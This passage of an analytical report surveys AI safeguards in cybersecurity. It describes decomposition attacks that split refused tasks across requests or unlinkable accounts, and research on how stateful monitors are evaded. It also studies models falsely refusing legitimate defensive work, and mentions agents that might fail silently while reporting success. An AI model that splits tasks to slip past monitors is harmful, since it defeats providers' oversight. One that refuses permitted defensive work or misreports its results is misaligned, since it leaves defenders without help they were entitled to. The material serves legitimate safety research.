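| Same, o3-mini | Correct answers | 77.7% | 81.2% |
| DecompBench, six agents | Refused | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Same | Fully completed | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| DecompBench, Qwen3-Coder-30B | Refused | 23.8% | 1.8% |
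| Same | Fully completed | 15.7% | 32.0% |

In both benchmarks, splitting made the most difference for the models that refused most often. OpenAI's o3-mini answered most of the biology questions when asked directly, so splitting could add little. On harmless questions that a model was willing to answer, splitting led to worse results. Splitting therefore helps attackers avoid refusals but does not make the model better at the work.

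The biology scores somewhat overstate the uplift because the questions are multiple choice. A model that refuses gets no marks, but an attacker could still guess. Some of the parts did not look harmless. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of all the parts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, but these answers raised the scores by more than 40 points.

The parts in DecompBench were much less conspicuous. Three safety classifiers not used to build the benchmark labelled about 97% of them harmless. The refusal figures for split tasks also favour the agents, because declining any one part counts as refusing the whole task. When an agent did not finish a split task, it was usually because it could not do the work. Refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of these failures.

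GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. To check whether attackers needed a capable agent, they also gave the unsplit tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It did not refuse any of the tasks, but it failed to complete them. A stronger unrestricted model might have done better, so this check does not show how much uplift a well-equipped attacker would get.

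In July 2026, researchers tested four models through GitHub Copilot in a code editor. Across a full development workflow, all 816 completions were unsafe, compared with 8 of 816 in each baseline. One of the baselines used a single request to fix code.

Partial answers can also help an attacker. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models neutral-looking questions derived from 600 harmful aims, combined each model's answers, and had other models judge which combinations would help an attacker more. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% of the questions outright and held something back in another 19.2%, but its combined answers still compared well with those of the other models. DeepSeek's model refused 11.1% outright, and its combined answers were comparatively less useful. This is weak evidence about the effect of refusals, because the models differ in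 many other ways and some of the judges agreed poorly with each other. But it does show that safe completion has a limit, since a model that leaves out the alarming part of an answer may still supply the part an attacker lacked.

### What a monitor has to connect

What a stateful monitor can catch depends on which requests it is able to connect.

The parts of a split task are easiest to connect when they are turns in one conversation. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes STREAM, which adds a second model that reads the whole dialogue and warns the main model about hidden intent. It reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 51.2%. The same year, Chen and colleagues introduced a sequential monitor that rereads everything so far after each message and judges what the tasks would accomplish together.

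*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 agent transcripts. Monitors that judged the agent's current action ranked a random split attack as more suspicious than a random harmless run about 95% of the time. A harder test, of timing, counted a flag as useful only if it came after the agent had first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt harmless work, and one at message 71 would be too late.

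By this measure, every monitor did poorly on split tasks. The researchers also allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless runs, which would be far too many in practice. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, even a monitor that caught every attack would raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack at that rate.

A provider has to follow an account over time to connect its sessions. Brown and colleagues first tried a monitor that reads an account's most recent requests. It worked when a large share of them were harmful, but newer harmless requests could displace the revealing ones. They then kept the 30 most suspicious requests from each account's history, however old, and had a model judge these together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the chance of ranking a random attacker above a random ordinary user rose from 71% to 86%. With a smaller judge, it rose only from 76% to 79%. False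 positives still rose considerably when attackers mixed in many harmless requests.

Attackers can also use many accounts, as GTG-1002 did. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack and a monitor to catch it. A weaker open model directed agents running the stronger GPT-5.2 without giving any of them the whole goal. On a set of difficult security-contest tasks, the open model solved none alone and 37–40% with the agents. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught only about 20% of these attacks, though at the same settings it caught nearly every task split within a single conversation.

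Their monitor first scores each request for suspicion. It then converts the text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups it with similar earlier requests from any account. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to block the latest request. Few requests reach this last step, so about 99% of traffic is barely delayed.

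When harmless conversations outnumbered attack conversations by 100 to 1, this monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while blocking 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate, so the improvement is modest. With the researchers' example mix of 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, this monitor would block about 400 harmless conversations. Real attackers are probably rarer than 1 in 100, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The harmless conversations also came mostly from ordinary coding agents and web chats, so the false-positive rate would probably be higher for people who do security work.

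The researchers then had six people who fully understood how the monitor worked attack it for two months. One of their strategies was to present an attack as ordinary code review or debugging. The monitor flagged these attempts more often as related activity built up across sessions, because people who keep trying tend to reuse variants of the same request. Stateful monitoring can therefore help against a disguised maintenance request even when the attacker hasn't split the task. However, an honest developer who rewords a blocked request several times may produce a similar pattern.

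Grouping requests by similarity can also fail, because the parts of one project may have little in common. Liao and colleagues give the example of a robot builder who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They trained a small model to find past requests that serve the same purpose as a new one, even when the topics differ. A second model then judges the new request alongside the past requests that the first model found.

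In a test with reworded requests, the second model caught 39–54% of harmful ones when it saw one related request and 59–77% when it saw five, depending on which model did the judging. Liao and colleagues also hid the requests among 50,000 real user queries. The search's top result belonged to the same task 95.7% of the time, but this fell to 77.2% when they added similar requests with different aims. Similar requests are thus a bigger problem than a large volume of unrelated ones, and software maintenance produces many of them because thousands of people ask about the same libraries and errors.

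*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses no account information. One model groups requests by possible harmful purpose. A second detects repeats of earlier requests and reuses the earlier decision, so that a popular harmless question doesn't look like a coordinated attack. The monitor interrupted more than 76% of harmful tasks while blocking under 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, it intervened on average at the attacker's second or third request.

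The same experiment included a sequential monitor based on the 2025 design, which wrongly flagged over 10% of harmless requests. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the monitor was built to follow one person's conversation, but here it was run on a stream of requests from unrelated people.

### When attackers look like everyone else

The TwinGate results look much better than those of the other monitors, but its harmless requests came mostly from general collections of questions and instructions, so few of them would have matched the attacker's requests. Bowen Sun, who led that work, also led *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, which tests what happens when harmless requests do match the attacker's.

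An attacker can split a task into three coding requests, send them from three accounts and combine the answers on a private computer. If the provider cannot link the accounts, its records are identical to those it would have if three unrelated developers had each sent one of the requests for their own project. A monitor that relies on those records therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. Analysing the text more deeply or also checking the model's answers does not help, because neither shows who ends up with the answers.

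A simple calculation shows what this costs. Suppose an attack needs six parts, ordinary users ask for each part equally often, and the monitor cannot tell the two groups apart. If it blocks each request independently with probability *b*, the chance that all six get through is

$$(1-b)^6$$

When each part has a 10% chance of being blocked (*b* = 0.10), 53% of six-part attacks get through. Reducing that to 10% takes a *b* of about 0.32, and ordinary users who make the same requests face the same 32% chance of a block. The safety classifiers flagged roughly 3% of parts in DecompBench. At that rate, 83% of six-part attacks would get through if the flags were independent.

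The monitor can do better by concentrating on one part, because the attacker needs all six. The table compares these rules using invented figures. Its third column assumes that the attacker can retry each blocked part once, with an independent chance of success.

| Rule | Attacks that get all six parts | With one retry | Ordinary requests for these parts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every part 10% of the time | 53% | 94% | 10% |
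| Block every part 32% of the time | 10% | 52% | 32% |
| Block one chosen part 90% of the time | 10% | 19% | 15% |
| Always block one chosen part | 0% | 0% | 17% |

Only a rule that always blocks one part of the task still works when attackers can retry, but then nobody can get help with that part. The provider must also know in advance which tasks attackers will attempt and which parts they need.

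Sun and colleagues prove that concentrating in this way is the best that any monitor can do against attackers who try once, if nothing in its records distinguishes their requests from ordinary ones. The lowest achievable success rate for attacks is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

Here *B* is the average number of ordinary requests the monitor blocks, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. For a single task, *D* is the number of ordinary requests for its least popular part. If 100 ordinary users ask for each of the six parts above, *D* is 100. Blocking 90 of these 600 requests, or 15%, leaves attackers a 10% chance, as in the third row of the table.

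Stopping more attacks therefore always means blocking more harmless requests, unless attackers and ordinary users arrive in recognisably different groups. To measure this effect, the researchers collected 91 programming tasks that models refuse, which need 365 separate pieces of functionality, and added 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. When every ordinary user appeared as a newcomer, as the attackers did, stopping all the attacks required blocking 17.5% of the harmless requests. When ordinary users came from stable groups that the monitor could recognise, stopping them all required blocking only about 0.8%.

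Even in the favourable case, with a 1% limit on false blocks, attackers' success rate rises to 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen. Attackers also learn from what the monitor allows or blocks. In a simulation across many conditions, those who adjusted their approach in response succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for those who kept to one approach. The provider can't learn from these decisions in the same way, because it can't tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or a customer.

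The researchers also tested eight practical monitors, including versions of TwinGate, the 2026 clustering monitor and the 2025 sequential design. They allowed each to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Among the monitors that stayed within both limits, the best let 97.6% of attacks through in the main test. On unfamiliar kinds of task, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

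Recognizing the requests more accurately did not solve the problem. In one comparison, a monitor with perfect information about which piece each request was for stopped every attack, but only by blocking 22.3% of the harmless requests for those pieces.

These results are convincing for the situation they describe, but it is close to the worst case. The tasks are synthetic, the researchers wrote the harmless requests to match them, and nobody outside the companies knows how often real attackers keep their accounts separate. Anthropic eventually connected the accounts that GTG-1002 used. Real attacks may also include a part that few honest people want, such as the ScopeCreep developer's request to make antivirus software ignore certain files. A monitor that catches that part can stop the task without disrupting many honest users.

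A provider can also respond to suspicion with something milder than a block, such as sending the case to a human reviewer. This disrupts an honest user much less, so the provider can tolerate more false alarms. But the attacker may have every answer by the time the reviewer decides.

To overcome this limit, a provider needs evidence from outside the requests, or a way to make it harder to create new identities and try repeatedly. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable links between accounts, payment, limits on the number of requests, and restrictions on what people can do with the output. Each of these also makes the service less open to honest users.

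### The cost of keeping histories

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that to connect requests, their defence would need to store and search sensitive conversations. This raises questions about consent, how long to keep the data, who can read it and who checks that those readers follow the rules. They propose the defence as a way to decide which cases deserve attention, not as complete protection.

Maintenance requests are especially sensitive because they often contain an employer's private code. Customers' reaction to Anthropic's 30-day retention policy for Fable 5 suggests that this sensitivity is already a commercial problem. A shorter retention period would protect privacy better, but monitoring would miss tasks that an attacker spreads over a longer time.

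The amount of data is also a problem. Sun and colleagues report that one 40-gigabyte graphics processor running TwinGate can hold about 6 million past requests, which is 100 minutes of traffic at the 1,000 requests per second they used in that test. Connecting requests made weeks apart would take far more hardware, or a rule for discarding most requests.

Monitors that work across accounts can also be unfair. Liao and colleagues warn that unrelated requests can look like a harmful plan once a monitor combines them. A developer may therefore lose access partly because of what strangers asked, and would have trouble appealing, since a full explanation of the decision could expose other customers' conversations.

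Storing fewer requests only partly limits the harm from a breach. The account monitor from 2025 needs to keep no more than 30 requests per user, but it keeps the ones that look most suspicious. A security team's most suspicious requests would often describe unfixed flaws in its own systems, and anyone who broke into the monitor's records could read them.

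## Refusals that fell on defenders: a competition and a live incident

The companies do not publish how many honest users their safeguards stop. The best outside evidence comes from cases where everyone asking for help was a defender. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which researchers at the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI published in March 2026, covers refusals during a student competition. In July, responders at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also met refusals during a real break-in.

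### What the students asked

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of US students defend live computer systems while professionals attack them. The Scale AI researchers collected 2,390 prompts that students wrote during the contest, each a standalone question. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024.

A program searched each answer for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I can't help" or a reference to guidelines. The researchers meant this search to catch flat refusals, polite deflections and vague answers, and counted all three as refusals. By this count the models refused 291 prompts. Claude refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

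| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With a security-sensitive word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without one | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
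| Log analysis | 0% |

The organisers had approved everything the students were doing, but the models had no way to verify that. One student, who wanted to train teammates, asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama refused. The student had a good reason, but an intruder could have sent nearly the same request, and a careful person might also have hesitated. Some of the 291 refusals were therefore reasonable given the available evidence, even though every one hindered a defender.

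The data include no attackers, so they cannot show how much harm the same caution would have prevented. They also do not show whether the refusals affected the contest. The researchers describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its score but report no result.

### Problems with the labels

Three of the researchers checked the program's labels by reading 200 answers. The labels matched their majority verdict 80% of the time. The program labelled 50% of the answers as refusals and the three researchers labelled 35%, so the researchers call their published refusal rates upper bounds.

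That conclusion doesn't quite follow. The program flagged only 12.2% of all answers but half of the 200, so the sample can't have been an ordinary random draw. Presumably the researchers took about 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers. The agreement figures then imply that 65 of the flagged answers were real refusals and that the program missed 5 among the unflagged ones. Applied to the whole collection, these error rates give

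$$0.122 \times 0.65 + 0.878 \times 0.05 \approx 0.123$$

The overall refusal rate would therefore be about right, but only because two kinds of error cancel out. About a third of the answers labelled as refusals would actually be helpful.

These mistakes are probably more common in some tasks than in others. The program also searched for warnings such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A complete answer about a suspicious file may well call it potentially malicious, and good advice on hardening a server may explain what an open port could be used for. This error seems most likely in malware analysis and system hardening, the two tasks with the highest refusal rates in the study. The 43.8% figure could come from as few as 16 prompts.

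The study still shows that models turned away a fair number of defenders. Its ranking of the tasks is much less certain.

### Why a claim of authorisation might backfire

The researchers offer two explanations for why models more often refused students who said they had permission. A justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive and needs closer scrutiny. Alternatively, attackers pretend to be security researchers so often that models may have learned to treat such claims as part of a jailbreak.

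A simpler possible explanation is that the requests with claims of authorisation were more alarming to begin with. People tend to explain themselves when they know a request sounds bad. A student asking for a password-guessing tool has a reason to mention the competition that a student asking how to read a log file doesn't have.

To test for this, the researchers had a model rewrite the refused prompts without the claims and sent them again. The refusal rate for this group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In the summary *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026), one of the researchers, presents the drop as evidence that authorisation makes refusals more likely.

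The test is weaker than it looks because the researchers report no control in which they sent the original prompts again unchanged. Models often answer the same prompt differently on a second try, so some of the refused prompts might have succeeded anyway. The researchers also didn't retest the prompts that the models had already answered, some of which might have been refused the second time. The rewriting could also change more than the claim. In the one example in the paper, it turned a competition "try-out" into a "challenge" and dropped the mention of training a team.

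The samples are also small. The published rates imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained a claim of authorisation, so the drop to 13.7% represents roughly ten prompts. The study's most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both a claim of authorisation and a security-sensitive word. The other rates suggest that this was 5 refusals out of 10.

Students who claimed authorisation met more refusals, and the claim clearly didn't protect them. This experiment can't establish whether it made refusals more likely.

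Campbell also reports that models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage that was already happening. The effect disappeared if the prompt also contained a security-sensitive word or a claim of authorisation.

### Why a word list predicts refusals so badly

The researchers call security-sensitive vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal, since prompts with one of their 11 listed words were refused 2.72 times as often. But simple statistical models trained on the listed words and authorisation claims predicted refusals only slightly better than chance. They scored 0.572 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random refused prompt above a random answered one, and guessing would score 0.5.

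Both results can be true because the listed words are rare. For a feature that is either present or absent,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{R - F}{2}$$

where *R* is the share of refused prompts that have the feature and *F* is the share of answered prompts that have it. The published rates imply that about 12% of the refused prompts and 4% of the answered ones contained a listed word. That gives an AUC of about 0.54, and adding the authorisation claims would raise it slightly. A listed word makes a refusal much more likely, but nearly nine in ten refusals involved none of these words.

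Embeddings did far better, with an AUC of 0.827. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a whole text, so two questions about the same attack get similar numbers even if they share few words. The researchers conclude that models refuse prompts that are similar in meaning to harmful content, and that defenders can't avoid such prompts because they have to discuss attacks to stop them.

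This is plausible, but embeddings also capture a text's topic, style and level of detail, and any of these could explain the prediction. The labelling errors could also make the prediction look more accurate than it was. If the program labelled helpful answers about malware as refusals, an embedding could predict those errors from the topic alone. Similar prompts also often had different outcomes. Among the ten closest neighbours of a refused prompt, models refused only 32.7% on average, compared with 12.3% for the neighbours of an answered one.

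A developer who deleted a few trigger words from a filter would fix only a small part of the problem.

### The same models with their refusals removed

Claude, GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways besides their safety training, so comparing them can't show how much that training hurts performance. In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each against a publicly available copy that someone else had modified to suppress refusals. The models were a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen.

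The four models rarely refused analysis tasks outright. When asked whether code was vulnerable, what kind of flaw it had or which lines were at fault, all four gave a usable answer more than 90% of the time.

The results for repair were different. The researchers asked Gemma to patch 59 known flaws in Java programs, and they worded the request in three ways. One version used ordinary code-review language, one added that an internal security review had permission to inspect the code, and one used professional security terms. The original Gemma produced 32 usable patches with the ordinary wording, 13 with the authorised wording and 8 with the security terms. The copy without refusals produced 40 with the ordinary wording and a combined 80 with the other two, so its average didn't drop.

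| Code and wording | Tasks | Usable patches, original Gemma | Usable patches, refusals removed | Passed all checks, original | Passed all checks, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, ordinary | 59 | 32 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| Java, authorised or security terms | 118 | 21 | 80 | 0 | 5 |
| Python, ordinary | 71 | 68 | 61 | 6 | 5 |
| C and C++, ordinary | 65 | 62 | 54 | 7 | 4 |

This is better evidence about authorisation than the competition, because the code and the task stayed the same and only the wording changed. At least for this model and these Java programs, truthfully describing the work as a security review made it much harder to get a patch. With ordinary wording, the original model did as well as the altered copy, or about as well, and sometimes better, so its safety training didn't generally make it worse at repairs.

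The wording could also worsen the answers that the model did give. Gemma named the correct type of flaw in 23.0% of cases with the ordinary request but only 17.25% with the authorised wording, while the altered copy's score barely changed. Developers might never notice a worse answer, as they would a refusal. The effect was not consistent, since Qwen's score on the same task rose from 12.0% to 14.5% with the authorised wording.

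A patch could count as unusable because the model refused or because the test software couldn't read what it wrote, so the Java figures aren't pure refusal rates. Li and colleagues also caution that removing refusals may change other things about a model. They tested the security wordings on repair tasks only in Java, and few patches from either version worked. Both models are much weaker than those most companies would choose for serious security work.

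Neither study measures the separate safety classifiers now used with the strongest models. These classifiers can block a request that the model itself would have answered, and Hugging Face's responders encountered safeguards of this kind.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out over a weekend. The system entered through a malicious dataset, ran code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. At the time, Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI later acknowledged that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had carried out the attack during a test, according to Fortune (2026).

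The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read all of them, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The responders first sent this work to leading commercial models. The logs contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. With it, they finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company, which would have been a good reason to do so even without the refusals.

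The first disclosure didn't name the commercial models, but Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical account from 27 July, identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's engineers wrote that the safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one", as quoted in TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). The models refused "a large part" of the work.

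These refusals were mistakes by Anthropic's own published standard, which lists incident response and reverse-engineering malware as benign uses. The contents of the logs probably triggered the company's classifiers, which check everything the model reads. An investigator's files may contain far more attack material than an attacker's requests do. For example, the developer in OpenAI's ScopeCreep case asked about certificate errors and would have looked much less suspicious than Hugging Face's responders. The usual fallback from Fable to Opus might not have helped, because Opus also refused.

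The security research group Cisco Talos wrote in August that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention a delay. Cisco sells security products, and Talos used the incident to argue that companies should control the safeguards on their own AI. Talos also made the fairer point that Hugging Face could change models quickly because hosting open models is its business. A hospital or school district probably couldn't switch as quickly.

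Refusals may do more damage when an agent works unattended. A person who meets a refusal can try another tool, and at Hugging Face people noticed the problem and changed the model. The Scale AI researchers warn that an agent responding to an intrusion might fail silently and report that it had finished, leaving the system exposed. Its instructions would probably describe it as an authorised security agent, but that may not prevent a refusal.

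Others quickly used the incident in arguments about policy. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that defenders can't rely on tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, points out that Delangue's business depends on open models and that he has long opposed restricting them. The company was more restrained in its written account, where it advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident and added that this was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

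David Sacks, who had defended the order against Fable 5 in June, now wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. That principle would have helped Anthropic in June, when a Chinese model could do the same work as Fable 5 on the flaws in the Amazon report.

### Reports from researchers and developers

Other reports from 2026 describe similar problems, but they are mostly anecdotes or come from companies with something to sell.

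./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a November blog post, is one of the clearest anecdotes. A senior engineer working on his own product asked Claude Code for easy security improvements. It found one flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, hosted in Europe, which confirmed the flaw, fixed it and checked the result. He knew that Anthropic offers verified access, but objected to waiting several business days, verifying his identity and losing exemptions from data retention.

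His account closely matches a typical maintenance request. He owned the code, the flaw was simple, and the model had found it. Anthropic's policy for its newest models has also allowed searches for flaws in source code since September. But he doesn't say which model he was using or which step triggered the block. Perhaps it was the proof that the flaw could be exploited, which is closer to what the policy prohibits. We can't tell from one angry post how often this happens, although he writes that it had happened to him before.

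InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from July, collects several professional researchers' accounts of a more gradual rise in refusals. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said that researchers can hardly confirm a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. A suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice, or appear only in a rare configuration. If a model refuses to help reproduce it, a team can be left unsure whether the flaw needs an urgent patch.

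Paolo Stagno, the technical director of Crowdfense, said his colleagues use leading commercial models mainly to reverse-engineer programs, and use local systems to find flaws and write exploits. They do this partly because of refusals and partly because an undisclosed flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and the company doesn't want such material to leave its machines. Chris Thompson, who heads RemoteThreat, blamed the safeguards more directly, saying they push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM. Some researchers complained that even after verification, the same request might get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

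Security vendors have begun to build products that account for these refusals. TechTarget reported in September that 15 vendors had formed the Agentic SOC Alliance, which proposes a design that lets customers switch to another AI model when a request fails. ExtraHop, which sells threat detection, described a test in which its agents investigated signs that someone was exploiting a known Windows flaw. Many models refused at first, and one major model refused throughout.

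These companies benefit when customers believe that a single AI provider is unreliable, and none of them published a refusal rate. A security team might also want several models even if none of them ever refused. Palo Alto Networks, another vendor, found that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests and that different models tended to find different ones.

Cisco Talos recommends that organisations start recording how often their models refuse. These records would help everyone, including vendors, because the public evidence so far consists of one contest with old models and a handful of stories. We know from the stories that models sometimes refuse defenders and what harm this can do, but not how common it is.

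### Are some false refusals worth the price?

Anthropic deliberately accepts false refusals, as its wide safety margin for Fable 5 shows, and this is reasonable when the possible harm is large enough. A study of only honest users will always make refusals look pointless because it excludes the people refusals are meant to stop.

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to bring down bridges, but they rarely do, partly because their long training also teaches professional ethics. An AI model can give the same abilities to people who never had that training. By this argument, a refusal that wouldn't stop an expert may still be useful, because it keeps expert help from people who lack the skill.

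The Hugging Face incident also supports this side. OpenAI had disabled some of the attacking models' safeguards for its test, which led to a real intrusion. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the incident. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the IT services company WWT, calls the attack the clearest demonstration of why refusals exist, but argues that blanket refusals do little against determined attackers and reliably obstruct defenders.

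The usual objection, that attackers don't face these refusals at all because they can use open-weight models or remove a model's safety training, is only partly true. The Scale AI researchers, Cisco Talos and the blogger all make some version of it. Talos studied chat logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed online, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers mostly used closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. Safeguards on those models therefore reach many attackers, although the logs also showed hackers getting past them easily. The sample may exaggerate the share of closed models, because it drew on records from tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini and includes only hackers who were careless with their files.

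Pushing attackers towards open models also has a cost, because companies lose the chance to catch them as OpenAI caught the ScopeCreep developer.

Hugging Face finished its investigation with GLM-5.2, a freely available model. An attacker could have used that model too, so Anthropic's refusals withheld almost no ability that wasn't available elsewhere. In the earlier comparison, *H* was close to zero, while *C* was unusually high because an intrusion was under way. The same goes for the engineer's one-line fix. In cases like these, a false refusal adds very little safety, and it is hard to defend as a necessary downside of preventing severe misuse.

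The argument for a wide margin is much stronger for work that open models can't yet do well, such as turning a difficult flaw into a reliable exploit, although refusing such work also hurts defenders more.

Even where the total harm from refusals is acceptable, defenders bear most of it. An incident responder may get several security refusals in one night, while a web developer may never get one. Large companies can keep a second model ready, but a small organisation under attack may have only the model that has just refused.

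## Relaxing safeguards for verified security professionals

An incident responder and an intruder can send a model the same log file. The file doesn't show which of them has permission to work on it, so a better classifier would not help. AI companies mainly respond with verified access, which means checking the person or organisation in advance. Linder and colleagues object to trusting what users say about themselves, but their objection largely doesn't apply when someone has checked the user's identity.

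OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that Google has started one too, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

### How OpenAI's programme grew

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it justified the pilot by noting that "find vulnerabilities in my code" is an ambiguous request, much like the one that caused the trouble in June. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also affect developers while it adjusted its classifiers.

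On 14 April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it added further levels. Customers at the highest level got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the evidence that they can be trusted, as well as on the model. In a post with the same title, Willison (2026) found the announcement hard to follow and noted that a company called Persona processes the photo of each applicant's government ID.

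GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses two requests to compare the access levels. The first asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw, which a defender might use to check a fix. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either blocked this or offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the demonstration and a vulnerable test server to run it against, though its safeguards still blocked requests to steal credentials, evade detection, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with the second request, which was to try the demonstration on a live server. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive, not more capable.

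On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised all this into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table gives the rules as OpenAI described them at the end of November.

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Not needed | Adults and organisations | Organisations only |
| Main uses | Secure code review, patching, threat modelling | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting reported flaws, checking patches | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research |
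| Safeguards | Standard | Reduced refusals on some general models | Reduced refusals on more models, plus access to specialised cyber models |

Neither tier removes every safeguard. Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to their own customers.

### Trained refusals and added classifiers

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often its models respond to advanced requests, such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher system privileges.

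| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The first two rows show the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level guardrails that screen cybersecurity requests but doesn't change what the model learned to refuse in training. Removing the guardrails raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so Sol itself refuses about 98% of these requests, and OpenAI had to train a different model to get answers.

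The system-level guardrails may block many requests even though the gap is small. If they and the model refuse mostly the same requests, removing either one will hardly change the total. The guardrails stopped about a quarter of the 2.0% that Sol was willing to answer. To find out how many of the requests Sol refused would also have been stopped by the guardrails, OpenAI would have to run a willing model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber behind them, and it has published no such test. It also has not said how many requests the evaluation contains; if there were 400, the gap would amount to two answers.

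The test also provides very little evidence about how useful Daybreak Blue is, because it leaves out most of the work Blue is for. Sol may readily read an intruder's logs or repair a login page. If a classifier is all that blocks such work, removing it could make a large difference. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio made this point in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, saying that Blue fixes the problem Hugging Face's responders had faced. He was right about the kind of problem, but those responders were using Claude, which OpenAI's programme does not cover.

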